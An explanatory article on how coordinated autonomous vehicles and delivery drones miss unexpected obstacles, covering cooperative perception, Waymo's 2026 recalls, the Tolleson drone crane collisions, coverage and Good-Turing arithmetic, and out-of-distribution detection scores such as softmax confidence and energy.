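# Unexpected obstacles in coordinated autonomous vehicle systems: detection, planning and fallback

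## What do coordinated vehicles share, and what is an unexpected obstacle?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all of the driving, with no human at the wheel, within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer has approved it. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers, are the most familiar kind. One American operator had 3,000 of them in February 2026 and gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026).

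Coordinated vehicles may use the same map and software version, radio each other about what lies ahead, or call on the same office staff when they get stuck. But a person or sensor has to notice an obstacle before the vehicles can share information about it. If a piece of furniture fell onto the road two minutes ago, they may not have any information about it yet.

### From sensors to steering

Textbooks split driving software into five steps: sensing, recognition, prediction, planning and control. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (laser ranging) measures three-dimensional shape, cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures speed, even through rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. Recognition software combines the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position and usually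 a class such as "car" or "cyclist". Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, the planner picks a path and a speed, and the controls steer and brake to follow them.

Current systems separate these steps less clearly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that recognises objects, predicts their movement and proposes paths. The model still produces explicit objects and a road layout, partly so that a separate layer can check each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo calls that layer independent but also says the main model produces signals for it, so the check may miss an object that the main model misses. Either way, the planner cannot steer around an object that recognition missed.

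### Five things that vehicles may share

In a hypothetical case, five connected cars are following one another along a motorway at 110 km/h, and a sofa that fell off a removal van is lying across their lane. Whether the information the cars share can help depends on who supplies it and how quickly it changes.

The operator supplies the map. High-definition maps record lanes, kerbs and signs in fine detail. Waymo treats its own as a "prior", an input used alongside the live sensors and most useful in poor visibility or on complicated roads. According to Waymo (2020), a car that detects a change in the road can reroute itself and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time. Lasting changes, such as a new crosswalk, are added to the map, in some cases after the mapping team has checked them. The map shows an empty lane where the sofa is because the sofa was not there when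 the survey car passed.

The developer supplies the vehicles' software, which changes only with a new release. Waymo (2023) compared its updates to giving one car a driving lesson that teaches the whole fleet. Every car also gets the same gaps. If the engineers never trained the recogniser on sofas, none of the five cars can classify an object as a sofa. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several vehicles fail together because they share a weakness, and identical software is the most obvious cause.

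Of the information that coordinated vehicles share, live observations change fastest. In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units send each other what they sense. They can send raw sensor data, features that a neural network has extracted from the data, or a finished list of objects. *A Systematic Literature Review on Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes raw data as the most detailed and as needing the most bandwidth, and object lists as needing the least. The Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Automation Research* (2022) reports that the European standards body ETSI has proposed one to ten messages a second. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 31 metres between messages at the slowest rate and 3 metres at the fastest. ETSI's message format can describe both objects and free space, which is area that sensors have positively observed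 to be empty. A sofa on the road has no transmitter, so a vehicle or roadside sensor has to detect and report it, and the receiving car then has to merge the report with its own data.

Vehicles can also share planned paths. Each vehicle sends its own, which is out of date as soon as it replans. A car might announce a lane change so that the one behind can open a gap. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of the field, adds that receivers need not act on such a message and that every participant should drive competently whatever the others do, which matters a great deal for obstacles. If the lead car announces a swerve, the four behind it learn about the swerve but not necessarily about the sofa it is avoiding.

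Finally, the vehicles share the operator's remote assistance staff, who answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path without steering it. Waymo had about 70 such agents on duty at any time in February 2026, roughly one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. They respond when a car asks and do not watch it continuously. The median delay is about 150 milliseconds each way from American centres and 250 from those abroad. Over the longer link, a question and answer take half a second, in which a car at motorway speed travels 15 metres, and the agent also needs time to look at the picture. Staff can therefore do little for a car that is about to hit the sofa, though they can help one that has already stopped in front of it.

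Practice varies between companies. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical inquiry into seven American companies, reports that Tesla's staff may take over and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies declined to disclose how often their vehicles need help. The report also cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo says the car evaluates the advice and remains in control of the driving, but it evidently does not always reject bad advice.

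### Fleets, radio networks and central control

Vehicles can share some of these five things without sharing all of them. A robotaxi fleet shares a map, software and staff because one company owns them all. Its cars may also share what they observe, but Waymo describes its cars uploading road changes for distribution to the fleet, which differs from one car warning the next by radio. Fox News' *Waymo teams up with Waze to spot potholes faster* reports that information about potholes found by the robotaxis now also reaches city authorities and ordinary drivers through the navigation app Waze.

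Vehicles that exchange sensor data directly by radio may have different makers and software, and no staff in common. Vehicles under a central controller also take instructions from it. One such controller is the intersection manager, a program that assigns each approaching vehicle a time and path through a junction. The engineering body SAE International grades this kind of cooperation from A to D, and the Federal Highway Administration describes the grades as "here I am and what I see" (A), "this is what I plan to do" (B), "let's do this together" (C) and "I will do as directed" (D).

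Many real fleets belong only to the first group. The Federal Highway Administration wrote in 2022 that American development had concentrated on vehicles that drive without any outside input, although it saw a consensus forming that cooperation could make them safer. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) states that it does not mean to suggest automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. Central control is further from use on public roads. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a system in which roadside equipment directs merging vehicles, with a test procedure meant for simulators and test tracks. The Federal Highway Administration's page *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)* gives its goal as assessing whether even a small pilot is feasible, and that pilot would focus on vehicles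 with partial automation at most.

If the five cars on the motorway belong to a robotaxi fleet with no radio link, the second car gets no direct warning from the first and has to rely on brake lights and its own sensors. With a radio link, it may receive the sofa's position. Under a central controller, it may receive an order to change lanes, but only if the controller has received a report of the sofa.

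### Five kinds of unexpected obstacle

The shared model is the picture of the world that a group of vehicles has in common: the map, the object classes, the objects reported so far, the planned paths, and the assumptions about how others will behave. An unexpected obstacle is anything that makes the planned path unsafe and is missing from the shared model, in the wrong place in it, or described incorrectly. It need not be rare or solid. A flood counts, and so does an ordinary pedestrian whom no sensor has detected. At least five things can go wrong, and a fix for one often doesn't help with another.

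The sofa in the lead car's path belongs to none of the classes the car's network was trained to recognise. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists lost cargo, wildlife and debris among the usual examples of such objects. The networks it reviews assign every pixel of an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Because the set has no class for unknown objects, the network often gives a wrong answer with high confidence. The remedy is a detector that flags unfamiliar objects, or one that measures solid shapes in the road without having to name them, rather than a more recent map.

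Sometimes every object is familiar but the arrangement is odd. When a pickup truck is towed facing backwards, the recogniser correctly labels it "truck", but the prediction step may then forecast that it will drive off in the direction it faces. A detector of unknown objects may well miss the problem, since nothing in the scene is unknown. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the sensible course is to turn around even if the lanes beside it are physically clear. The company uses a vision-language model, a network that relates images to general knowledge expressed in words, to suggest another route in such scenes. It also acknowledges that these models are too slow for real-time control, so they can help with a fire some way ahead but hardly at all in the last second before an impact.

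Another kind of unexpected obstacle is a change made since the map was last correct, such as a detour, a temporary stop sign or a crane that went up after the morning survey. The sensors may detect these easily, but the car also needs to give live data precedence over the map and share the correction quickly. A fleet has an advantage here, because one car that detects a change can alert all the others.

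Better recognition does not help a car detect something hidden from all its sensors. *Vehicle-to-Everything Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a child who runs into the street from behind a parked food truck. The car needs a second viewpoint or a lower speed. The Federal Highway Administration's *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor-Data-Sharing Messages* describes a live demonstration in Atlanta in 2025. A roadside camera detected a pedestrian crossing in front of an emergency vehicle, and a roadside radio unit broadcast the detection. An automated car approaching from behind the emergency vehicle yielded, although it had no line of sight to the pedestrian. In simulations of scenarios chosen to test this problem, the technique cut pedestrian collisions by up to 98 per cent. The agency lists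 radio delay, lost messages and sensor error as conditions for future testing. If no sensor in the group has a view of the obstacle, the car still has to rely on a lower speed.

The last kind of unexpected obstacle is one that a car detects but misjudges. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The car should have stopped, and all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the same fault because they shared software. Waymo also had common control of the cars, which let it narrow the operational design domain of every car the same day. It used weather-related restrictions and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at times and places where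 flooding was more likely. These changes did not improve the cars' ability to judge water, and a permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May.

One obstacle can be of several kinds at once, because the kind depends on which car encounters it. The sofa belongs to no class the lead car's software was trained to recognize, and it is hidden from the second car, close behind. If the lead car's software labels the sofa as flattened cardboard and broadcasts that label, the second car receives a report of the sofa but misjudges it.

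### Out-of-distribution and unexpected

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike a learned system's training data, so the system's test results are no evidence that its output for that input is reliable. Researchers do not agree on a much narrower definition. Shoeb and colleagues reserve the term for objects from entirely unknown categories and call a strange example of a known category, such as an atypical vehicle, an anomaly. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, use "anomaly" for the unknown categories themselves, and note that others apply it even to a car in a new colour. The broad sense of OOD is more useful for driving because it also covers whole scenes. Chan and colleagues excluded 85 pictures of night and extreme weather from their numerical tests because those pictures differed so much from the training data.

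OOD describes how an input relates to the training data, while "unexpected obstacle" describes how a physical object relates to the planned path and the shared model. The sofa is both, which makes it a convenient but slightly misleading example. A ball that rolls into the road may resemble thousands of training images and still be unexpected, because no map or message included it a second earlier. A parked car with a home-made wooden body may resemble nothing in the training data but pose no threat because it is well clear of the lane. A detector that flags only unfamiliar inputs would flag the wooden car and miss the ball.

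Chan and colleagues built their benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods, around much the same distinction. In one part, which has 100 images, an anomaly is any object outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes, anywhere in the image. In the other part, which has 327 images, an obstacle is anything that stands on the road surface, familiar or not. They added the obstacle part because class boundaries are fuzzy (a rickshaw might or might not count as a car) and because a driving system needs the road ahead to be clear of every hazard, whatever its class. But the obstacles they chose, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, are all anomalies too, so a method can do well on both parts without being tested on a familiar object in the wrong place.

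## Why do some obstacles fall outside whatever vehicles share?

An object enters the shared model only if some participant senses it, represents it in a form that others can use, and passes it on before they reach it. The participant may be a vehicle, a roadside sensor or a person, such as a surveyor who updates the map. A short argument leads from there to the claim that every vehicle needs some protection of its own:

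1. A vehicle that relies on the shared model alone can avoid an obstacle only if somebody has sensed it, represented it and passed it on in time.
2. With some obstacles, at least one of those steps fails.
3. A vehicle that relies on the shared model alone will therefore sometimes drive towards an obstacle about which it has no usable information, so it needs its own means of avoiding a crash.

Those means include on-board sensors, a planner that prioritizes live detections over the map, and a lower speed where visibility is limited. They may not be enough, since a car's own sensors can also miss an obstacle.

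Few people would dispute the first premise, which is close to a definition. People mostly disagree about how often the second one holds. If the steps failed once in a billion kilometres, an engineer could accept the argument and still decide to spend the money on something else.

### How many connected vehicles have a view?

Suppose that a share p of the vehicles on a road is connected, meaning able to send reports to the others, and that n vehicles have a view of an obstacle. Each of the n is unconnected with probability 1 − p. If the vehicles are independent, so that one being connected makes it no more or less likely that its neighbour is, then the chance that all of them are unconnected is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one connected vehicle has a view is therefore

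1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one vehicle in ten is connected and three vehicles can see an obstacle, the chance that none of the three can send a warning is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent.

| Share connected | No vehicle in view | 1 vehicle | 3 vehicles | 10 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Heavy traffic makes up for a low share of connected vehicles, but coverage rises slowly as traffic increases. If one vehicle in ten is connected, 29 vehicles must have a view of the obstacle for coverage to reach 95 per cent. That is conceivable on a busy motorway but very unlikely on a country road at night.

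Assuming that each car is connected independently of its neighbours overstates coverage, because operators concentrate robotaxis in a few cities and often on the same streets. If the overall share stays at 10 per cent but connected cars always travel together, so that three neighbouring cars are either all connected or all unconnected, coverage drops from 27 per cent to 10 per cent. If the connected cars instead spread out so that no two of them ever had a view of the same obstacle, coverage would rise only to 30 per cent.

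A connected vehicle can also have a view of an object and fail to detect it. If it detects the object with probability s, ps replaces p in the formula. At s = 0.8, the 27 per cent falls to 22 per cent. Even that figure holds only if the vehicles' misses are independent, which is doubtful when they run the same software.

### A police car that is also a road closure

Detecting an object isn't enough if the shared model can't represent what matters about it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Californian police practice called a traffic break, or rolling road block. One or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where a crew can remove debris or clear an accident. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he moved to the state, but he slowed down and stayed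 behind the police anyway.

On 6 November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass patrol cars that were closing the road behind them, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The car had presumably detected the patrol cars, since it was trying to get around them, but it failed to identify the road closure.

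Cooperative perception might not have helped the cars behind. If the Waymo car had broadcast an object list, it would have contained several slow vehicles with accurate positions and correct classes. A receiving car with the same software could have planned to overtake them too. The patrol cars could have solved the problem by transmitting an instruction not to pass, but only if somebody had already defined such a message and fitted the equipment.

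Information can also go out of date while a car is using it. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. An officer can withdraw an instruction a second after giving it, and a car that has lost sight of the officer cannot detect whether the instruction still applies.

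### The crane that went up after the survey

Two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart on 1 October 2025. Although drones are not road vehicles, the case is unusually clear because investigators timed almost every step. *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

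Amazon told the NTSB that its ground crews normally scan the surrounding area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That day they scanned at about 06:58 and found nothing that would obstruct normal flights. The crane had been at its work site since 05:30, but its crew didn't raise it until between 07:30 and 08:00, after the scan. The first drone took off on its delivery at 09:47, and its data stopped at 09:49, when it was about 46 metres from the crane. The scan was almost three hours old by then and had been out of date since the crane was raised roughly two hours earlier.

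Nobody made an obvious mistake. The survey was correct when the crew did it but wrong within about an hour. If crews scan every T hours and cranes go up at random times, a new crane stays off the map for T/2 hours on average and T hours at worst, plus the time it takes to change the routes. With scans at about seven and at noon, T is five hours and the average gap is two and a half hours. Hourly scans would probably have caught this crane at around nine o'clock, but they would have missed one that went up at 09:15 until the next scan.

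Changing what the survey recorded might have helped more than surveying more often. A mobile crane was already parked on the site at 06:58, and a folded crane at a building site is fairly good evidence that it will be raised later in the morning. A surveyor who lists only what currently blocks the route will leave out the folded crane.

The second collision is harder to attribute to the age of the survey. The crane operator felt the first impact at 09:49, stopped work, and was examining the damage when the second drone arrived. That drone had left Amazon's delivery centre at 09:56, seven minutes after the first strike, and contact with it ended at 09:58. The operator knew about the obstacle before the second drone took off, but was not a participant in Amazon's shared model. The second drone also took off even though another from the same fleet had already hit the crane. The NTSB's account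 doesn't include the reason for this or what the drones' own sensors detected, so it is unclear whether they missed the boom or reacted too late.

The reported heights do not quite agree either. The planned route and the first drone's last recorded altitude were both about 200 feet (61 metres). The crane operator estimated the boom's height at 197 feet but put the impacts between 150 and 165 feet. On any of these figures, the route had almost no margin over a crane that can reach 300 feet.

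An August 2026 copy of the case on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of the agency's investigations, gives its status as "Factual report" and lists no probable cause. The timings are therefore official findings, but any explanation of why the drones hit the crane is still an inference. Amazon resumed deliveries two days after the collisions, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the company's internal review found no fault in its systems and that it introduced extra visual inspections for moving obstructions. If the system worked as designed and two drones still hit a crane, the design relied too heavily on a map that was correct only at 7 a.m.

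### Do fleets run out of surprises?

Operators can reasonably reply that one car's encounter can lead to an update for every car. If the kinds of obstacle are limited in number, a large fleet should eventually meet hardly any new kinds.

A fleet can use the Good-Turing estimate to measure how well its records cover the types of obstacle it meets. Alan Turing devised the estimate during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The chance that the next event will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. Suppose a small fleet has logged 20 objects on the road: eight tyres, five mattresses, three ladders, two deer, one canoe and one piano. Two types have turned up exactly once, so the chance that the next object is of a new type is about 2/20, or 10 per cent.

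Each of the 20 reports in the log can be checked against the other 19 to see whether its type would have been new to a fleet that had only those. A mattress would not have been new, because four other mattress reports remain, but the canoe and the piano would have been. So two of the 20 would have been new, and there is no particular reason to expect the chance to be different for the 21st.

The operators are right that the share of reports describing a new type of obstacle usually falls as the log grows, because reports of familiar objects such as tyres and mattresses accumulate. But the number of new types per month can still rise, because a bigger fleet has more encounters. If 10 per cent of 20 monthly reports describe new types, the fleet meets two new types a month. If the fleet grows until it files 500 reports a month and 1 per cent describe new types, it meets five.

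Waymo's fleet also gives enough rides for very rare events to happen regularly. At 400,000 rides a week, an obstacle unlike anything the fleet had met before would turn up about 21 times a year even if only one ride in a million included one. A clean record would not rule out such a rate. When an event has not happened in N independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no events. A million rides without a certain kind of accident are therefore compatible with a rate of three per million, which would mean more than one a week at Waymo's volume.

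The Good-Turing estimate can mislead. It assumes that the next event comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones, but that mixture changes when a fleet moves into a snowy city or onto freeways. It covers only logged events, so it leaves out any obstacle that the software missed and the car happened not to hit. It also doesn't measure harm, so a new kind of plastic bag counts the same as a new kind of concrete barrier.

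Its worst weakness here is that somebody has to decide what counts as a type. Each construction zone has its own arrangement of cones, signs, barriers and workers, so software that handles 49 of them may fail at the fiftieth. Logging all 50 as "construction zone" makes the type look fully known when it isn't.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo's experience in 2026 is a test of fleet learning, because the company recalled its cars for entering closed freeway lanes, updated all of them, and then had to recall them again for the same problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists by date the 13 incidents that led to the first recall, which covered 3,871 cars. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into scheduled construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On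 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

Waymo told the regulator that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that doesn't recognise the zone lacks information, but one that recognises it and drives in to avoid another hazard has ranked the dangers badly, and a better map or a report from another car might not change its decision.

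Waymo's remedy addressed both. New software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

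Rivers reports from the second recall, which covered 4,488 cars, that eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three did so on 9 November. The last three did so even though Waymo had made a change on 6 November to keep its cars away from such closures. *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) describes this as a change to the cars' operating scope, while *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) calls it a software update. The first description better fits the stated aim, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A change in operating scope can keep a car away from a closure only if somebody has told the operator about the closure.

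California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department cited two incidents in particular, the attempt to pass the patrol cars and three robotaxis entering a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department stressed that both happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action in response to the events of May. Before the ban ends, Waymo must demonstrate that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the second recall on 20 November.

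The incident counts alone are not enough to refute the claim that fleets learn. There were 13 incidents in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, but the two periods are not directly comparable. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, its fleet had grown by the autumn, and the second recall also covered its newer, sixth-generation system. The incident rate may well have fallen, but nobody can tell without the number of freeway miles driven or, better still, the number of closures that the cars passed correctly.

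The incidents do count against the stronger claim that a fleet can handle a kind of obstacle once it has met one. Waymo sent its remedy to every car within two weeks, so the problem was the remedy itself rather than its distribution. The software learned something about closed lanes from the spring incidents, but evidently not enough to handle the closures that the cars met in October and November.

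Something similar seems to have happened with school buses. Waymo cars would stop for a bus and then set off again before it had turned off its flashing lights or withdrawn its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). All the affected cars had received updated software by the time Waymo filed that report in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had deployed the update. Stopped school buses are common, and the cars must have detected them, since they stopped at first.

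Waymo's update for handling officers who direct traffic by hand has had better results so far. Waymo completed it on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall, and no repeat of the problem is known. Only a few weeks have passed, though, and the first new incident that the recall lists after the June remedy did not happen until October.

The 13 spring incidents also show a practical problem with Good-Turing, which is that an operator could justify almost any estimate by choosing how to group incidents into types. If all 13 belong to one type, "closed freeway lane", then no type has occurred exactly once and the estimated chance of a new type is zero. If they are grouped by date, only the 11 April incident is alone in its group, and the estimate is 1/13, or 8 per cent. If every incident counts as its own type because the car was in a slightly different position, the estimate is 100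 per cent. Good-Turing also assumes that incidents are independent, and these were not, since seven cars with the same software went wrong on one day.

### What crash rates can and cannot settle

A car can occasionally mishandle an odd obstacle and still be much safer than a human driver. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers mentions alongside the recalls. If that figure is correct, Waymo's cars have one serious crash for every 20 that people would have over the same distance. That would be an enormous benefit, and a regulator who ignored it and looked only at mishandled obstacles would be making a serious mistake.

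Comparisons of this kind divide the number of crashes by the distance driven, usually in millions of miles, and compare the result with an estimate for human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) offers some outside evidence that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. It also reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road. Both findings can be true, because if crashes triple while mileage quadruples, the rate falls by a quarter.

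But a falling rate compares Waymo only with its own past, while the 95 per cent figure compares it with human drivers and so depends on which drivers and roads are included. Waymo describes its human benchmarks as statistically comparable. A fair benchmark has to match Waymo's mix of cities, road types and perhaps times of day, and allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report. Freeways are a particular worry because Waymo only launched freeway service in 2025 and has suspended it twice since, so its record may consist largely of driving on slower streets. If so, a low overall rate would be weak evidence about how its vehicles handle closed lanes at freeway speed.

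Crash rates also leave out events that end without a crash. Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a comparison of serious crashes could omit all of them. This is encouraging, and may mean that the cars' own sensors and brakes protected people after the software misread the closure. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars avoid hitting things well enough that the attempt to pass the police would probably not have ended too badly. But 11 incidents is a small sample. If they were independent, even a 24 per cent risk of collision per entry would produce no collisions in 11 entries about one time in 20.

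An average over all crashes can hide a bad result for one kind of crash. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, two of which involve unusual obstacles. Automated cars have five over the same distance, four of which involve unusual obstacles. The automated cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes overall, but twice as many involving unusual obstacles. Whether Waymo's figures follow this pattern is unknown, but the company's account of its advantage makes this worth checking. Wilkins quotes a spokesperson saying the cars reduce the crashes that come from "human impairment, distraction, or error". A computer doesn't get drunk or look at its phone, but that doesn't help it work out what a weaving patrol car means.

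So good crash figures strongly support putting automated cars on the road, but they give little reason to leave out protection against unreported obstacles, because the cars in those figures had on-board sensors and brakes the whole time. Nobody has measured how a fleet would perform if it relied on shared information alone.

### Would connecting every vehicle close the gap?

Much of the trouble so far comes from low coverage, so a natural proposal is to connect every vehicle and put sensors along the road. The coverage formula extends easily. If q is the chance that a roadside sensor covers the spot, and roadside sensors and vehicles are independent, then the chance that some connected participant has a view is

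1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

If one vehicle in ten is connected and three vehicles can see the obstacle, placing roadside sensors over half the network raises coverage from 27 per cent to 64 per cent. If every vehicle is connected, coverage is complete whenever at least one other vehicle can see the obstacle. The roadside camera in Atlanta is an example of how much a well-placed sensor can help.

For the first vehicle to arrive on an empty road, n is zero, so the formula reduces to q and connecting more vehicles makes no difference. Some vehicle is always first, and on a quiet road at night it may be alone for several minutes. Only a roadside sensor can warn it, so the proposal requires working sensors covering every stretch of road that automated cars use.

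People who block a road on purpose are a more promising source of warnings. The closures in Phoenix were planned, the patrol officers intended to hold up traffic, and the crane crew in Tolleson knew where their crane was. Each time, someone knew about the obstacle before the vehicle reached it and could in principle have sent a message. Requiring road crews, police and crane operators to report what they are doing in a standard form might prevent more incidents than another round of sensor improvements. It would still depend on people remembering to send the report, update it when crews move cones during a shift, and cancel it afterwards.

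No such rule can cover a sofa that falls off a removal van, because its owner doesn't know it has gone. Wild deer have no owner to report them. Obstacles like these can only be detected after they appear, and there may be too little time for any network to pass on a warning. If the sofa lands 50 metres in front of a car travelling at 110 km/h, the car reaches it in 1.6 seconds. The car's own camera has at least as good a view as any other vehicle's, so a message from another vehicle is unlikely to help.

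Full coverage also would not make the other steps more reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that some connected participant has every obstacle in view, represents it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and that 95 per cent of those correct reports arrive in time. The approaching car would then receive usable information about roughly 90 per cent of obstacles. That is far better than the 27 per cent ceiling at today's sort of coverage, and it would prevent many crashes. The car would rely on its own sensors and brakes less often, but they would still need to work just as well when it did.

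## How can a vehicle detect an object it was not trained to recognise?

If nobody has reported the sofa, the approaching car has only its own sensors, and the software that interprets them usually works from a fixed list of classes. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel, has to assign the sofa to classes on that list, perhaps "car", or "road" if the upholstery is grey. An object detector, which draws boxes around objects, can leave the sofa without one. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that ordinary training teaches a detector to treat every unlabelled object as background. If the training images included a few unlabelled sofas on the pavement, the detector learned to ignore sofas, and the planner doesn't receive even a low-confidence box.

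### Low scores and high confidence

A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits for K classes are f₁ to f_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)).

The probabilities always add up to one, which leaves nothing over for "none of these".

An invented network has three classes: car, truck and road. A familiar car gets logits of 12, 7 and 8, while the sofa gets only 2, −3 and −2 because it doesn't match any class well. The exponentials of the sofa's logits are 7.39, 0.05 and 0.14, which add up to about 7.57. Softmax therefore gives "car" a probability of 7.39/7.57, or 98 per cent. The real car gets the same probability because its logits are all ten higher than the sofa's, and softmax depends only on the differences between an object's logits.

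Real networks behave in much the same way. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and it picked a digit with an average confidence of 91 per cent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that the problem follows from the structure of ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU network applies a different linear function in each region of its input space. If an input moves far enough from the training data in one direction, the logits change in proportion to the distance, the gaps between them almost always widen, and the highest probability approaches 100 per cent.

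### Scores from the classifier's own outputs

The simplest detector flags an input when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. This works better than the noise experiment suggests, because familiar inputs tend to get even higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel compared random pairs of a real digit and a noise image, the digit had the higher confidence in about 90 per cent of pairs. Softmax confidence is therefore useful for ranking inputs by familiarity, even though it is misleading as a probability.

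The method also raises false alarms over familiar objects that resemble more than one class. A large van might get logits of 12 for "car" and 12 for "truck", so each class receives half the probability and the van could be mistaken for an unfamiliar object. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found that this becomes a serious problem with hundreds of similar classes. They proposed using the maximum logit without softmax and treating a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar object.

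Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used all the logits. Their score, in its simplest form, is

E(x) = −log(exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K)),

and a higher energy indicates a less familiar input. The three invented objects compare as follows.

| Object | Logits (car, truck, road) | Highest probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
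| Familiar car | 12, 7, 8 | 98% | 12 | −12.0 |
| Large van | 12, 12, 2 | 50% | 12 | −12.7 |
| Sofa | 2, −3, −2 | 98% | 2 | −2.0 |

A softmax threshold of 90 per cent would wrongly flag the van and pass the sofa, while the other two scores classify both correctly. Liu and colleagues explain the difference with an identity: the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the maximum logit. This is −12.02 + 12 for the car and −2.02 + 2 for the sofa. Both sums are −0.02, so softmax gives the two objects the same confidence even though their energies and maximum logits differ. In a real example, a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles was 99 per cent confident about a photograph of a house number and 100 per cent confident about a picture of the kind it was trained on, but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19.

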